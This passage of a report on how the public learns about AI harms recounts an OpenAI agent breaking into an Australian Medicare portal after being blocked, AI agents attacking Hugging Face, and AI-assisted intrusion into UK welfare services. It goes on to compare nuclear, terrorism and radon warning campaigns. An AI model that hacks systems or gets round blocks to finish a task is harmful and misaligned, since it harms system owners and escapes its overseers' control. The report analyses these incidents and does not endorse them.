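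The Medicare break-in stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI had given an agent the task of finding out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) recounts. The agent hacked into a statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and the public heard about it 97 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, makes it possible to divide up the delay:

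- For up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of old activity that it began because of Hugging Face.
- For about 29 more days, OpenAI knew and Australia didn't. OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later.
- For the last 14 days, at least some officials had the email and the public didn't know. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

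OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later apologised. Its first email said it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, but IT-Online's account of the apology lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. In both accounts, the agent reached no patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

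The British public heard much sooner. The DWP evidently knew something was wrong by Friday 27 November, when it took some online services down, and it confirmed a cyberattack on Saturday. On Monday the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. The government has not named the attackers. It hasn't identified the tools either, and Burnham's assessment is not a completed forensic finding, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes.

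The DWP attack is the only one of the three that ordinary people could have noticed, because a service they used stopped working. But a benefits website that won't load looks the same whether the cause is an AI-assisted attack or a faulty update. People needed the department to tell them what had happened, that payments would continue, and that nobody would lose benefits if the attack made them miss an appointment. In the other two cases, citizens had nothing to see, so they depended on disclosure. In Australia, that meant waiting for a company to review its records, an agency to read its inbox and a government to decide when to speak.

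### What repeated polls can and can't show

If the public learned anything from these incidents, answers to repeated poll questions should have changed. Reuters and Ipsos have repeated two relevant questions, one of them covered by The Straits Times. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports on a yearly poll by Bentley University and Gallup. The Existential Risk Observatory has also repeated its open-ended question about extinction.

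| Question (paraphrased) | Earlier result | Later result | Which of the three incidents became public in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative effect on society? | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | None |
| Reuters/Ipsos: could AI escape control and endanger humankind? | About the same, August 2025 | 62% of voters, October 2026 | Hugging Face and Medicare |
| Bentley–Gallup: does AI do more harm than good? | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, published July 2026 | Hugging Face at most |
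| Existential Risk Observatory: name three possible causes of human extinction | 24% named AI, December 2025 | 34%, after the summer of 2026 | Hugging Face, perhaps Medicare |

The rise from 36% to 39% may be noise, though it made headlines because 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about as large, the two polls would differ by 3 points or more roughly one time in six even if nobody had changed their mind. Only 11% called AI's effect positive, and the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer.

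The dates give a stronger reason to doubt that the incidents explain the difference between the August and September polls. The August poll came after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and the September poll closed four days before Australians heard about Medicare. Between the two polls, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, a colleague put the chance of it within a decade at more than 10%, and major AI companies called for slower development. News about Hugging Face continued during this period and may have contributed, but the resignation and the companies' calls fit the timing better.

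The warnings also seem to have reached more people than news of the Hugging Face attack did. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown, while most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the attack. A national poll and a few focus groups aren't comparable, and people may claim to follow news that they only half remember. Still, the focus groups are the most direct evidence on whether the public heard about the attack, and they suggest that many people didn't.

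The question about AI escaping control covers the most relevant period, and the answers hardly changed. The incidents may have made no impression, or the question may be too easy to agree with, since anyone who has seen a film about a robot uprising can agree that AI "could" escape control. Someone who agreed in 2025 because of a vague idea of a machine turning evil, and in 2026 because of Hugging Face, would have learned something without changing the percentage. The polls also sampled different groups, which could hide a small change. The October figure is for voters, while the August 2025 poll covered 4,446 adults, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

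Bentley and Gallup found the largest shift in overall opinion, but the incidents probably had little to do with it. Semafor reported the results eight days after OpenAI's announcement, and a yearly survey usually takes longer than that to publish after the interviews. Opinion had improved for two years before it worsened. Semafor linked the change to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms, and nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

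The Observatory's open question gives the best evidence that what people have in mind changed, and the 10-point rise is probably too large to be chance. But the resignation and the company warnings happened in the same period as the attacks, so the attacks may not be the only cause.

The campaign for the US midterm elections on 3 November also makes it harder to tell what people learned from the incidents. Anger about noisy data centres was already putting pressure on politicians, and both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, called for federal action. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. When a party leader takes a position on a danger, some supporters will change their survey answers to match, whatever they know about the latest hack.

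Researchers could learn more from a survey that happens to be under way when news breaks, by comparing people who answered just before with similar people who answered just after. Jordi Muñoz and colleagues described this method and its pitfalls in 2020. An Australian poll in the field on 24 September would have suited it well, because the news came without public warning and the American midterms mattered less there. Pollsters could also ask people whether they had heard of an incident, what happened in it and what the first sign was. None of the four repeated questions covers any of this, and none of the later results is recent enough to reflect the DWP attack.

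### Warning shots

In debates about AI risk, a "warning shot" is a limited disaster that shocks people into preventing a larger one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied similar events, which he called "focusing events", in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares how American politics responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or points to greater harm in future, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

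The last condition matters because officials and companies who hear first can prepare an account that suits them. The DWP attack came fairly close to meeting it. The Medicare break-in didn't, since OpenAI knew about it for at least 43 days before the public did. The documents tabled in parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready.

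Birkland also found that the effect of a disaster depends on which groups are ready to use it to push for change. Scientists and engineers were organised enough to press for better protection after earthquakes, but no comparable group lobbied on hurricanes at the time, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Many organised groups now work on AI, and governments have responded. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the break-in strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Burnham ordered a review of cyber defences across government and announced a Cabinet committee on AI.

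That supports the idea that incidents get politicians' attention. But Birkland's theory is about political agendas, and a country can pass a good law after a disaster even if most of its citizens couldn't describe what went wrong.

One objection to relying on warning shots is that the first big disaster, such as an engineered disease or a loss of control, may be too big to recover from. Smaller incidents can fail to frighten people enough. In a series of experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learn of a near miss often take more risk afterwards, because they treat a lucky escape as a success. People become more careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

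The Australian government presented the Medicare break-in as both serious and minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, reassured the public that its impact was "relatively minor". Marles's description was reasonable, because the agent took no personal records, whereas the 2022 breach at the phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers. As the theory of social amplification would predict, the Medicare case matters mainly for what it suggests about other agents. Albanese explained this part well when he said that the portal had blocked the agent and it had found a way round, and anyone who remembers that has learned one step of a harm pathway.

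People can also draw incompatible lessons from the same event. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with a leading commercial AI model, the model's safety restrictions blocked its questions because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), which was published before the attacker was identified. It then emerged that American models had carried out the attack, and that for the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests.

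Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards, and that security teams should use advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Each lesson suits the person or company drawing it. They may all be partly right, but someone who follows the argument could form a firm opinion about regulation without learning what an intrusion looks like.

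Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much it would cost to solve and gradually loses interest. Justin Gallagher's 2014 study of American flood insurance found a similar pattern, in which the number of policies jumped in the year after a flood and then gradually returned to its earlier level. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded area, the increase was only a third as large. Almost everyone who knows about the Hugging Face attack learned about it from the news, much as people in the dry communities learned about the floods.

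It is too early to say whether people will forget the 2026 incidents in the same way. More may follow, and repetition could either hold people's attention or make such incidents seem normal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK. The centre also said that these attacks exploit old weaknesses, and that AI makes attackers faster and more persistent at lower cost but gives them no new abilities. So the most useful lesson for the public from an AI-assisted attack may be ordinary security advice, such as changing a stolen password.

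### Public records of AI incidents

After news coverage of an AI incident ends, searchable public records could preserve what people learned from it. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (opened in 2020) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (2023). Members of the public can submit news reports to the database, and its editors group reports of the same event under one entry. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which scans large numbers of news articles and sorts the relevant ones.

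Both are good at collecting harms that reporters have already linked to AI, such as deepfake fraud, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. An entry can also bring together facts that came out months apart. Someone who read only the first story about Hugging Face would not know whose agent it was or that agents had probed the site in May.

The records leave out harms that the news doesn't cover. A database built on press reports could not have included the Medicare break-in during the 97 days before the press reported it. The records also leave out harms that nobody traces to AI, such as a job that an employer never advertised or a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. A rise in entries may mean that AI is doing more harm or that journalists are paying more attention, so the totals don't measure how often AI causes harm.

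Editors also have to make difficult judgements. In the DWP case, they must decide whether a prime minister's impression is enough to call something an AI incident. The Medicare case is hard to classify under the OECD's definitions. An agent broke in, but it isn't clear that anyone was harmed, so the case could count as a hazard rather than an incident.

Compulsory reporting would fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, usually within 15 days. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but users of an affected website won't learn from the summaries that they need to change their passwords.

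Researchers, journalists and policymakers use the public incident records, but no published study seems to have measured whether ordinary people do. They have little reason to. The entries help readers find out which company was involved and what kind of harm occurred, but are much less useful for judging whether something odd on their screen is the start of an incident. To help with that, an entry would need to record the first sign anyone noticed, who was in a position to notice it and what stopped the harm. At Hugging Face, for example, the first sign was unusual patterns in server logs, which the company's own AI system flagged.

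## Earlier campaigns on nuclear war, terrorism and radon

Governments were teaching people about unfamiliar dangers, including nuclear war, terrorism and radon, long before AI became one. Each of these three has something in common with AI harms. A full nuclear war has never happened, terrorists hide their preparations, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, has no colour, smell or taste. The campaigns are also old enough to show what people did with the information.

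### Drills and booklets for nuclear war

American schoolchildren in the 1950s learned what to do in an atomic attack from *Duck and Cover*, a short film that the Federal Civil Defense Administration released in 1952. A cartoon turtle and a calm narrator explain that an atomic bomb gives off a flash brighter than the sun, and that anyone who sees it should drop down at once and cover their head, under a desk if they are in a classroom. Schools practised this in drills.

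The film's advice to get under a desk makes sense several miles from a nuclear explosion, though people later mocked it because a desk is no protection close by. The light arrives almost instantly, but the blast takes roughly five seconds to travel each mile, and it breaks windows over a wide area. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher called Yulia Karbysheva saw the flash and, without knowing what had caused it, told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. The shock wave shattered the windows a couple of minutes later. None of the children was cut, but flying glass badly injured Karbysheva, who had stayed on her feet.

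Civil defence had a political purpose too. The historian Guy Oakes has argued that American officials wanted the public to see nuclear war as manageable, so that people would keep supporting nuclear deterrence. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how the reassurance continued into the 1980s. In late 1981, three-quarters of Americans in one poll expected a nuclear war within a few years. Thomas Jones, a senior defence official, said that people could shelter in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". The public doesn't seem to have been reassured, since by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons.

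The British booklet *Protect and Survive* gave more detailed instructions. It told households to build a refuge inside the home, store two weeks' worth of food and water, and paint their windows white to reflect heat. A siren with a rising and falling note would warn of an attack. Because people can't sense radiation, the government chose three bangs or whistles as the signal that fallout was coming.

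The British government had planned to distribute its civil defence booklet *Protect and Survive* only if war seemed close, but press interest led it to put the booklet on sale in 1980. Many people who read it in peacetime found it absurd. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, and Raymond Briggs's graphic novel *When the Wind Blows* (1982) follows an elderly couple who trust the official advice and die of radiation sickness. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from a few thousand in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. The plan to base American cruise missiles in Britain probably contributed more to this growth than the booklet did, but the booklet gave the campaign something to ridicule. In the terms of Witte's theory of fear appeals, people could carry out the instructions but doubted that the instructions would work.

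### What *The Day After* changed

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, while another estimate is just over 80 million. The film follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. They see American missiles rise from silos nearby and realise that Soviet missiles will arrive in about half an hour. Viewers therefore saw a cue and a harm pathway, but didn't learn what they could do about either. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war.

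Anti-nuclear campaigners hoped the film would win people over, and supporters of deterrence feared it would cause mass panic, but neither happened. Doctors cleared their schedules for distressed viewers, yet the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by phone before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Opinions about weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. President Reagan gained support, although his critics had expected the film to hurt him. ABC had interviewed his secretary of state, George Shultz, straight after the film, which gave the administration the first chance to explain the film's meaning.

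Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found much larger effects in a household survey, reported in *Fallout From The Day After*. They questioned people two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one, wanted less to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

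These results are compatible, because people can become gloomier without changing their opinions on defence policy. But many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, though other news could have contributed, since the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany that same week. People who say they intend to protest also may not do so.

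The film also did not start a wave of fear. The feeling that nuclear war was near had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film came out, as Powell points out in a master's thesis.

The film may have mattered most through its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to starkly reverse his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, since Reagan went on insisting that the missiles go to Europe and hoped that a missile-defence system would prevent war. Reagan did sign a treaty to eliminate such missiles in 1987, but nobody can separate the film's effect from that of other events in autumn 1983, such as a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real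 attack.

### Whether people need a memory of disaster

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the influence of the film *The Day After* to its viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and other bombed cities, a reference point that people lack for AI.

The part about bombed cities fits Britain, Germany and Japan much better than the United States, where the film had its famous broadcast. Enemy bombers never reached mainland American cities, and most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked 311 American children and teenagers how the world might be different in ten years. About 70% brought up nuclear weapons or a destructive war, though she hadn't mentioned war. Almost none of them could have remembered 1945, but they had grown up with drills, films and photographs.

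Some fears spread without a photograph of a real event. Many American parents check their children's Halloween sweets for poison or razor blades, and hospitals have offered to X-ray the sweets. The sociologist Joel Best found no confirmed case, in decades of news reports, of a stranger killing or seriously injuring a child with a poisoned Halloween treat. Fear of asteroids also spread without such a photograph, though it is better founded, and British adults named asteroids more often than AI as a possible cause of extinction.

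By contrast, most people were indifferent to radon, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1986 that it caused between 5,000 and 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year. *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) lists several likely reasons. Radon is natural, so people have no one to blame. They have lived in their homes for years without obvious harm. The cancer takes many years to develop, and no doctor can prove that radon caused a particular death.

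People can fear nuclear war, which has hardly ever happened, while ignoring radon, which kills thousands every year. They seem to need a picture of the harm, though it doesn't have to come from memory. Hiroshima surely helped people picture nuclear war, because it left images that nobody could dismiss as fiction. The AI incidents of 2026 left mostly server logs and company statements. Films have supplied plenty of images of AI, but seldom of harms like voice cloning.

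### Colour-coded terrorism alerts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans could easily picture terrorism but couldn't tell when another attack was likely. In March 2002 the government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a five-colour scale from green (low risk) to red (severe risk).

According to Shapiro and Cohen's 2007 article *Color Bind*, the US government tried to design its colour-coded terrorism alert system carefully but never explained what evidence would justify each level. Most people also didn't learn what to do when the colour changed. One orange alert in 2003 listed power stations, dams, trains, bridges and banks among the possible targets and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID.

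Surveys from the period show that people could do little with the information. In March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level. In other polls from around that time, 57% found the system useful and 9% had changed their routine because of an alert. The system succeeded if awareness means knowing the colour, but a poll that measured only that would have missed how few people changed what they did.

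People also lost trust in the color-coded terrorism alerts. In February 2003 officials lowered the level partly so that they could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, about 40% of the public thought that politics at least partly explained the alerts. Research had found that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly 3 points after major terrorism warnings, so people had reason to be suspicious even if officials were sincere. Local authorities stopped reacting too. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but took no such measures during later ones.

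The public had no way to learn whether terrorism alerts were accurate. After a storm warning, people can see whether the storm arrives. But a terrorism alert that scares off attackers looks the same as a false alarm, because no attack happens in either case.

The threat level had not changed since 2006, the Associated Press (2009) reported, and in November 2010 DHS was still showing "elevated" for the country and orange for airlines. A government task force reviewed the system in 2009 and found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). According to the summary published by Security Debrief, half of the task force's members still wanted to keep the colours because they were clear and easy to understand. The colours were easy to understand, but they conveyed very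 little information.

In 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded alerts. DHS promised to issue an alert when it knew of a credible threat and to include the information people needed to keep themselves safe, according to the announcement in City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. Each alert would have an end date, so that it couldn't stay in force for years by default. In 2015 DHS added bulletins about general trends, for when it had no specific threat to report. These let officials warn people earlier but brought back some of the vagueness of the old system.

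New York's transport authority adopted the slogan "If You See Something, Say Something" after the 2001 attacks, and the Department of Homeland Security began using it nationally in 2010. The campaign relies on the public to report possible threats. Reporting is easy, but "something" is too vague to help people recognize a threat. The authority once advertised that 1,944 New Yorkers had seen something and said something in a year. The New York Times reported in 2008 that none of those calls had led to the arrest of a terrorist. Terrorists are so rare that nearly every call was bound to be a false alarm.

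The slogan's best-known success involved a much better cue. On 1 May 2010, street vendors in Times Square saw smoke coming from a parked car and told the police, who found a bomb that had failed to go off. One vendor, Lance Orton, repeated the slogan to reporters. He had evidently heard it, but he might well have reported a smoking car anyway. The low number of terrorists caught doesn't prove that the slogan failed, because it may have deterred attackers or prepared people to speak up, and neither effect would appear in a count of calls.

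### Radon and the stages of taking action

Radon campaigns give firmer evidence, because researchers can count how many people buy a test kit. They are also unusually relevant to AI harms that people can't perceive, because people can't perceive radon either. *Promoting Radon Testing, Disclosure, and Remediation* (2011) explains that Congress gave the EPA no power to regulate radon in homes. The agency therefore relied heavily on informing people.

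In the late 1980s, a radon campaign in the Washington, D.C. area combined television news, public service announcements and cheap test kits in supermarkets. People bought more than 100,000 kits. *Communicating the risk from radon* describes what was evidently the same campaign as a success in marketing but not in public health. Doyle and colleagues estimated that about 33,000 homes in the area had radon levels at least five times the EPA's action level. Only 1.2% of these homes, or roughly 400, had convincingly fixed the problem as a result of the campaign. Many households never bought a kit. Others got a high reading and did nothing, or opened a basement window and sealed a few cracks, which seldom works at such high levels.

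The same researchers interviewed 303 people who had recently bought homes in Boulder County, Colorado, which had had no intensive campaign. More than 40% of the homes had been tested for radon at the time of sale, and owners fixed 54% of the tested homes that exceeded the EPA's level. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.2%, which is a share of all homes with very high radon levels, including those nobody tested. If Boulder homes above the EPA's level were as likely to be tested as the rest, about 22% of them were fixed (40% × 54%), still far more than in Washington. Homebuyers are already paying for inspections, and they can ask the seller to pay for repairs. However, many homes won't be sold for decades.

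A homeowner has to get through several steps before radon stops being a danger, and can drop out at any of them. The psychologist Neil Weinstein's precaution adoption process model divides the path into seven stages:

1. The person has never heard of the precaution.
2. They have heard of it but never considered taking it.
3. They are trying to decide.
4. They have decided against it.
5. They have decided to take it but haven't yet done so.
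6. They take it.
7. They keep it up, if it is something they have to repeat.

Stage 4 leads away from action, so someone who acts goes through stages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The model predicts that people at different stages need different kinds of help.

Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, tested this in Columbus, Ohio, where about 70% of homes had high radon levels. Everyone first watched a six-minute video with basic facts. The researchers kept people who then said they were undecided about testing their home or had decided to test it, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got a video showing that high radon levels were common in local homes. Another got a video explaining how to test, with an order form for a $7 kit. A third got both, and the fourth got neither. The researchers phoned the 1,897 participants nine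 or ten weeks later.

| Before the second video | Outcome | Neither | Local risk | How to test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Decided to test, or ordered a kit | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided | Ordered a kit | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had decided to test | Ordered a kit | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video helped undecided people make up their minds about radon testing, but by itself it didn't get them to order a test kit. It barely helped people who had already decided to test, whereas the order form and instructions roughly quadrupled their orders.

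The contrast is a matter of degree, because the how-to video also led many undecided people to decide. Weinstein and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that people may have decided to test because it was so simple and cheap. The model also roughly predicted how many undecided people would order a kit. After the how-to video, 36.4% of undecided people moved forward, and 32.5% of people who had already decided placed an order. If these are separate steps, 36.4% × 32.5%, or 11.8%, of undecided people should order a kit, and 10.1% did.

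The experiment also shows that people who say they have decided to act may not do so. Without further help, only 8% of those who said they had decided to test ordered a kit in the next two months or so. This is a reason to be careful with AI message experiments that measure only what people say they would do.

People did not fully apply even a clear risk message to their own homes. The risk video gave the share of local homes with high radon as 73%, but viewers estimated the chance for their own home at 54% on average. They raised their estimates for their neighbours more than for themselves.

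The participants were unusually receptive. More than three-quarters had a college degree, and all the participants had agreed to watch videos about radon. Weinstein and colleagues don't claim to have proved that distinct stages exist, or that people must get the messages in a particular order. A more complicated theory without stages might explain the same results.

Later trials confirm that the details of a message matter and that success is hard to predict. *Behaviourally-Informed Household Communications Increase Uptake of Radon Tests* (Timmons and Lunn, 2023) reports a trial of letters sent to 3,500 Irish households in high-radon areas. Of the households that received the usual official letter, 22% tested, compared with 33% of those that received a simpler version that stated the risk as a frequency and appealed to reciprocity. Adding a map of local radon levels made some people respond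 sooner, but overall uptake was only 26%. The researchers changed several things in the letter at once, so they can't tell which one helped. LSE's *Do healthy home checklists nudge people to test their home for radon* describes a Canadian trial in which households that received postcards with a link to a seller bought seven kits in total, while the control group bought one.

### Sweden's advice for crisis or war

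Sweden hasn't fought a war since 1814, but its civil contingencies agency sent the brochure *If Crisis or War Comes* to about 4.8 million households in 2018 and a longer edition to more than 5 million in late 2024. Both editions cover armed attack and other dangers, including disinformation and cyberattacks, which AI could make worse.

Much of the brochure's advice applies whatever the cause of the crisis. It recommends that households store water, food that needs little cooking, warm clothes, some cash and a battery-powered radio. These supplies will help if a cyberattack cuts off electricity or card payments, and households don't need to know whether a soldier, a criminal or an AI agent was responsible. The brochure also explains what the public warning siren means and where to find official information.

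To help readers spot disinformation, the brochure tells them to ask who published a claim, why, and whether the same information appears elsewhere. It also says that if another country attacks Sweden, any message saying resistance has ended is false. This simpler rule, like ringing back a relative to check a suspicious call, works however convincing the fake is. Hackers placed a similar message on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022, using a deepfake in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms.

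Delivering a brochure to every household doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it. Some will throw it away, and others will keep it in a drawer without storing any water. A better measure than delivery would be how many households, months later, can say what the siren means, have supplies at home and can tell an official message from a fake one. The radon trials suggest that the numbers will fall at each step.

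### A cue, an action and a source people trust

The more successful campaigns gave people a specific cue, something feasible to do and a source they trusted. *Duck and Cover*, for example, taught people to duck and cover when they saw a flash, which takes a second. The colour-coded terrorism alerts had a vague cue and no clear action, and then lost the public's trust.

The evidence for the three conditions isn't equally strong. Weinstein and colleagues tested the value of an easy action in a randomised experiment. The evidence for a specific cue comes from comparisons, such as the one between a smoking car and "something". The evidence for trust is the weakest, because the colour-coded system lacked all three conditions and nobody can say which failure mattered most. Shapiro and Cohen argue that trust can partly make up for a vague warning, because people will follow an alert without knowing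 the details if they trust whoever issued it, which is what a siren depends on.

The conditions can also hold when a danger isn't real. Parents who inspect Halloween sweets, for example, know what to look for and what to do, and have heard the warning from police and hospitals.

AI harms differ widely in how well they meet the conditions, although some of the entries below are matters of judgement.

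| AI harm | Specific cue | Feasible action | Source people could trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | An urgent request for money or secrecy | Ring the person back on a known number | The person whose voice the criminal copied |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Withdrawal from other people, which is gradual and has many causes | Talk to the person and seek help | Family, friends or a doctor |
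| Intrusion by an AI agent | Often none until a service fails | Keep some cash and supplies; change passwords afterwards | The organisation affected, which may be slow to find out or to speak |
| Disease engineered with AI's help | Illness that may look like a natural outbreak | Follow public health advice | Health authorities, for those who trust them |
| Loss of control | None in daily life; perhaps a developer's report of a failed test | Mostly political | Independent experts, who disagree about the risk |

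Cloned-voice fraud meets all three conditions, so a campaign about it could resemble a good radon campaign, with a short explanation and an easy step. For loss of control, the public has no equivalent of the $7 radon test kit to show whether a company still controls its AI systems. Only a trusted institution could provide the cue, as the British government planned to do for fallout. AI companies are poorly placed to do this alone, because a warning could hurt their business or make their products seem powerful, and the public may suspect them of playing down the risk or exaggerating it.

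An institution that warned the public about dangerous AI systems would also face the problem that undermined terrorism alerts. If the developer fixed the system in time, the public would see nothing happen and might doubt the next warning. The institution could keep some credibility by stating in advance what evidence would trigger a warning and publishing its findings afterwards.

Campaigners would also need to know which stage their audience has reached. When Weinstein and colleagues recruited in Columbus, nearly all the eligible homeowners had heard of radon, but about a fifth had never thought about testing, another fifth were undecided and nearly a fifth had decided against it. Many people are already worried about AI. Warning them again may be like showing the risk video to a homeowner who has already decided to test and needs an order form.

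## Courses, official warnings and media campaigns about AI

Public efforts to explain AI have different aims. Universities and schools mostly want people to use AI with confidence, fraud agencies want them to avoid losing money to scams, and campaigners want them to treat AI as an urgent political issue. Few organisers aim to build threat awareness, so most can say how many people they reached but not which threats those people can now recognise.

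### Courses for the public, pupils and staff

The best-known public course, Elements of AI, began in Finland in 2018. The University of Helsinki and the company MinnaLearn created the free online course to help people feel "empowered, not threatened" by AI. More than 2 million people have signed up. According to *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, more than 2% of Finns have attended.

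Many people who sign up don't finish. In Czechia, 11,498 of the 37,288 people enrolled (31%) had earned a certificate, according to *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*. That is a high rate for a free online course. To earn a certificate, students must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half of them right, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*.

Elements of AI takes 30 to 60 hours and has six chapters. The first five cover what AI is, how it works and where people use it. Harms come mainly in the sixth, *Implications*, which has a section on predicting the future, a section called *The societal implications of AI* and a summary. In the section on society, students learn among other things that video and photographs can be fabricated. Knowing this is only the first level of awareness, and by itself it could lead students to doubt genuine recordings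 too, as participants did in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments.

The section *About predicting the future* in the 2018 version of the course described two ways AI might wipe out humanity. In one, an AI becomes conscious and turns on people, as in *The Terminator*. In the other, an AI with no consciousness has the job of making paper clips and kills everyone to free up resources for more of them. The section called both stories "extremely unlikely". It argued that AI methods rest on principles people understand perfectly well, and that a system clever enough to defeat humanity would realise nobody wanted that many paper clips. It also raised the concern that the film distracted people from nuclear weapons, climate change and AI's more ordinary problems.

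The second story has aged better than the first. The OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal to look up a statistic, not out of hatred for Australians. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, but a student who had learned to dismiss the paper-clip story as science fiction would have struggled to understand it.

In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, with classroom examples (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). It has four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*). One aim is for pupils to make informed decisions about the risks and opportunities AI brings to themselves and others (OECD, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). UNESCO's 2024 framework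 for students has a similar scope, with 12 competencies in four areas, one of which is the ethics of AI.

According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, the 2025 draft of the European framework covered misinformation, privacy and other ethical questions across all 22 of its competences instead of as a separate topic. Pupils may learn more that way because they can, for example, encounter a false claim while using the chatbot that produced it. But it also makes it hard to tell how much time a school spends on harms.

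KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that the framework contributes to PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time. The test won't produce scores before 2029, and a single round won't show whether the framework caused any difference between countries.

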